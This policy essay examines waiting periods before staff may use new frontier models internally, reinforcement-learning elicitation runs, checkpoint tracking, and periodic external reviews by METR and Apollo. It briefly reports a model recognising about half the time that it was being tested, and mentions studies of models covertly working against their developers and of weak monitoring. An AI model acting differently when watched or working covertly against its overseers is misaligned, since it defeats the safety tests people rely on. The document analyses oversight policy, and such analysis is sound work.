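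Testers could use those six weeks to build environments and rehearse on a current model, since the new one doesn't exist yet. Six weeks would be enough for the earlier 31-day example, with new environments and two training runs. Anthropic seems to have had other priorities. Diario TI reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

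### Whether a training run fits

All three rules would allow RL elicitation during the wait because it is safety work. The table below compares the plans, using the earlier time budget and assuming that testers have training access from the first day. The last row adds a third long run to the earlier example.

| Plan | Time needed | 10 days | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
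| One 3.1-day run, prepared environments | 9 days | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| One 8.3-day run, prepared environments | 14 days | Too short | Borderline | Fits | Fits |
| Two 8.3-day runs, prepared environments | 23 days | Too short | Too short | Fits | Fits |
| Two 19.6-day runs, new environments | 53 days | Too short | Too short | Fits | Fits |
| Three 19.6-day runs, new environments | 73 days | Too short | Too short | Too short | Fits |

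Anthropic's 14 days are therefore just enough for one successful run of moderate length. The 60 days that Amodei wants in law would allow two long runs on tasks that take an agent hours, but the 20 business days in the EU's Code would not. A 60-day wait is also easier for a company to accept than a 60-day launch delay, because the company can sell the model during the wait.

Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't guarantee that anyone will run the test, however. The rule does not appear to promise outside evaluators access or require any particular test, and the end of the wait does not depend on a result. Anna Wang's proposal does require testing. She prefers a wait of a fixed number of days, but she also mentions one that lasts until the company meets some condition. A condition would suit RL elicitation better, because a failed run would extend the wait instead of leaving the testers without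 a result.

OpenAI already requires safety reviews rather than a fixed waiting period. One review comes before a model moves from research to practical use by employees, and another before it goes to outside users. OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back when it needed more time.

The company still has to decide what to do when the tests are inconclusive. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that an earlier Astra model was extremely good at hacking. The testers then told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was in a test. OpenAI released it anyway. If OpenAI also released a model after the testers' fine-tuning run had failed, the review would not protect anyone from a skill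 that the testers had been unable to bring out.

### When the checkpoint keeps changing

Developers continue to train a model while others test it, so it matters which version the waiting period covers. If the wait began with the first checkpoint, a company could do much of the training after testing had started, but if it began only with the final one, testers would have to start late. Anna Wang proposes giving every checkpoint its own waiting period. Staff could use only the exact weights the company had filed, and testers would have access to the same weights.

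She considered blocking further training during the wait but decided against it because it would give companies a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate in the meantime, and companies could use them all at once when the wait ended.

Frequent checkpoints would make long tests difficult. Suppose a company files a new checkpoint every seven days and must wait 10 days before its staff can use it. Testers who need 14 days to train and measure a copy would finish four days after staff had begun using the original. With a 90-day wait, they would finish in time, but about 13 checkpoints would be waiting at a time, too many to train a copy of each.

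The testers would have to fine-tune a copy of one checkpoint and run quick tests on the later ones. As with a near-final checkpoint before a launch, the quick tests would not show how much the later checkpoints gain from fine-tuning. The fingerprint would not help to compare the checkpoints, because even a tiny change to the weights produces a different code. Anna Wang mentions a version in which the wait starts with any checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the one the company finally uses. It would be uncertain when that wait begins, because the quick tests could not show whether two checkpoints gain similar amounts from fine-tuning.

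Anthropic's rule leaves more to the company's judgment. The 14-day period begins after the company has trained a model that "advances the frontier", so the company has to decide when training is complete and whether the model is enough of an advance. Anna Wang's rule would apply as soon as any checkpoint in a model family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Deciding what counts as substantially more capable also requires judgment, but she would penalise a developer that wrongly claimed its model was exempt.

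### What waiting costs

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of a waiting period using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the forecasts, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers can continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable. Gould and Bostock intend this as a criticism, since Amodei had written about gaining an extra year or two.

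The same estimate suggests that two months of testing need not nearly halt a company's research. However, it comes from a single forecasting model and does not measure what one company would lose to its competitors.

How far a delay sets a company back depends on whether its competitors also wait. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Rodriguez points out that a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers to its competitors. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, revised in 2025, allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Amodei accepts that voluntary action is not enough and wants the rules to bind every frontier developer.

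Outsiders also can't easily verify that a company has waited. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pre-training or will see the new one. It still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company's stock-market prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

The exemption for safety work is harder to check, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. In RL elicitation, for example, a team trains a model in hacking to find out how dangerous it could become. A team that wants to sell a better security product would use much the same methods, and the environments built for the safety test could later help train the next model. With a fingerprint of the weights on file, an auditor could confirm when the wait began and which weights it covered, but would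 also need records of what staff did with the model to check the exemption.

Some critics would tie internal use to public release instead. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes holding back a public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their internal research. Under that rule, launch would again be a sensible deadline for tests, at least for risks from using AI in research. But a company that wanted to use its best model for research would have another reason to launch quickly, so outside testers might get even less time than they do now.

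### Reviews at set intervals

Another response is to review a company's models at regular intervals, whether or not a launch is near. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 took this approach and covered internal models at four companies. This schedule suits long training runs because reviewers can choose when to start them, and a failed run delays a report rather than a product.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also came to think, from examples Anthropic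 had withheld from the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A conclusion that a model is safe because its abilities are limited is only as reliable as the measurement of those abilities. If elicitation was weak, the models could be closer to dangerous than they seemed, and METR had little confidence that the other protections would be enough. For internal risks, testers would mainly need to know what a model could do with the tools and further training that the company might give it. A periodic review allows time to find this out, provided the company gives the reviewers a way to train a copy of the model.

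Reviewers who work inside a company for months come closest to having that time. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a six-person Apollo team that will work within OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, training checkpoints and computing power for its own tests. Apollo had received its first checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 only 12 days before launch. Four months would be enough for every training plan in the table above.

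Apollo will use the time to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will not examine how much a bad actor could teach the models. The published terms that Mowshowitz quotes do not mention fine-tuning. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

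### How often to look again

Anthropic used to require a new full assessment of a model if it had become notably more capable on automated tests, or once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. This rule was in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety policy. Anthropic counted the improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them.

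A new version of the policy in February 2026 replaced this system with risk reports due every three to six months. The new version does not appear to keep accumulated fine-tuning gains as a separate trigger. A risk report can still cover such gains, but only if the people writing it look for them.

As progress speeds up, an interval set in months has to get shorter to cover the same amount of progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, three months covers about as much progress as six months did a year earlier. If gains from fine-tuning have sped up by a similar amount, even the shortest interval in the new policy is only about as strict as the old six-month rule was.

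Periodic reviews can also miss new models. Anthropic's risk report described the situation in July, and METR published its review on 20 October. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in between, on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks after the review. At the pace of Google's autumn launches, a developer would release about eleven models between two half-yearly reviews. If launches are spread evenly between such reviews, a new model gets its first review three months after launch on average.

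Amodei's proposed law would address this by requiring a risk assessment when a company starts to train a new frontier model, when it starts to use one internally, and at launch. RL elicitation would be more practical in the assessment before internal use, because testers would have a finished or nearly finished checkpoint to train. An assessment at the start of training could only draw on earlier models and forecasts.

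More frequent assessments are not necessarily more thorough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that a law could specify the reports well enough to stop an unwilling company from gaming them. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework to comply with California's law and a separate policy of its own. A law could make gaming harder if it required each report to state which checkpoint the testers had trained, for how long, and whether its score was still rising when they stopped.
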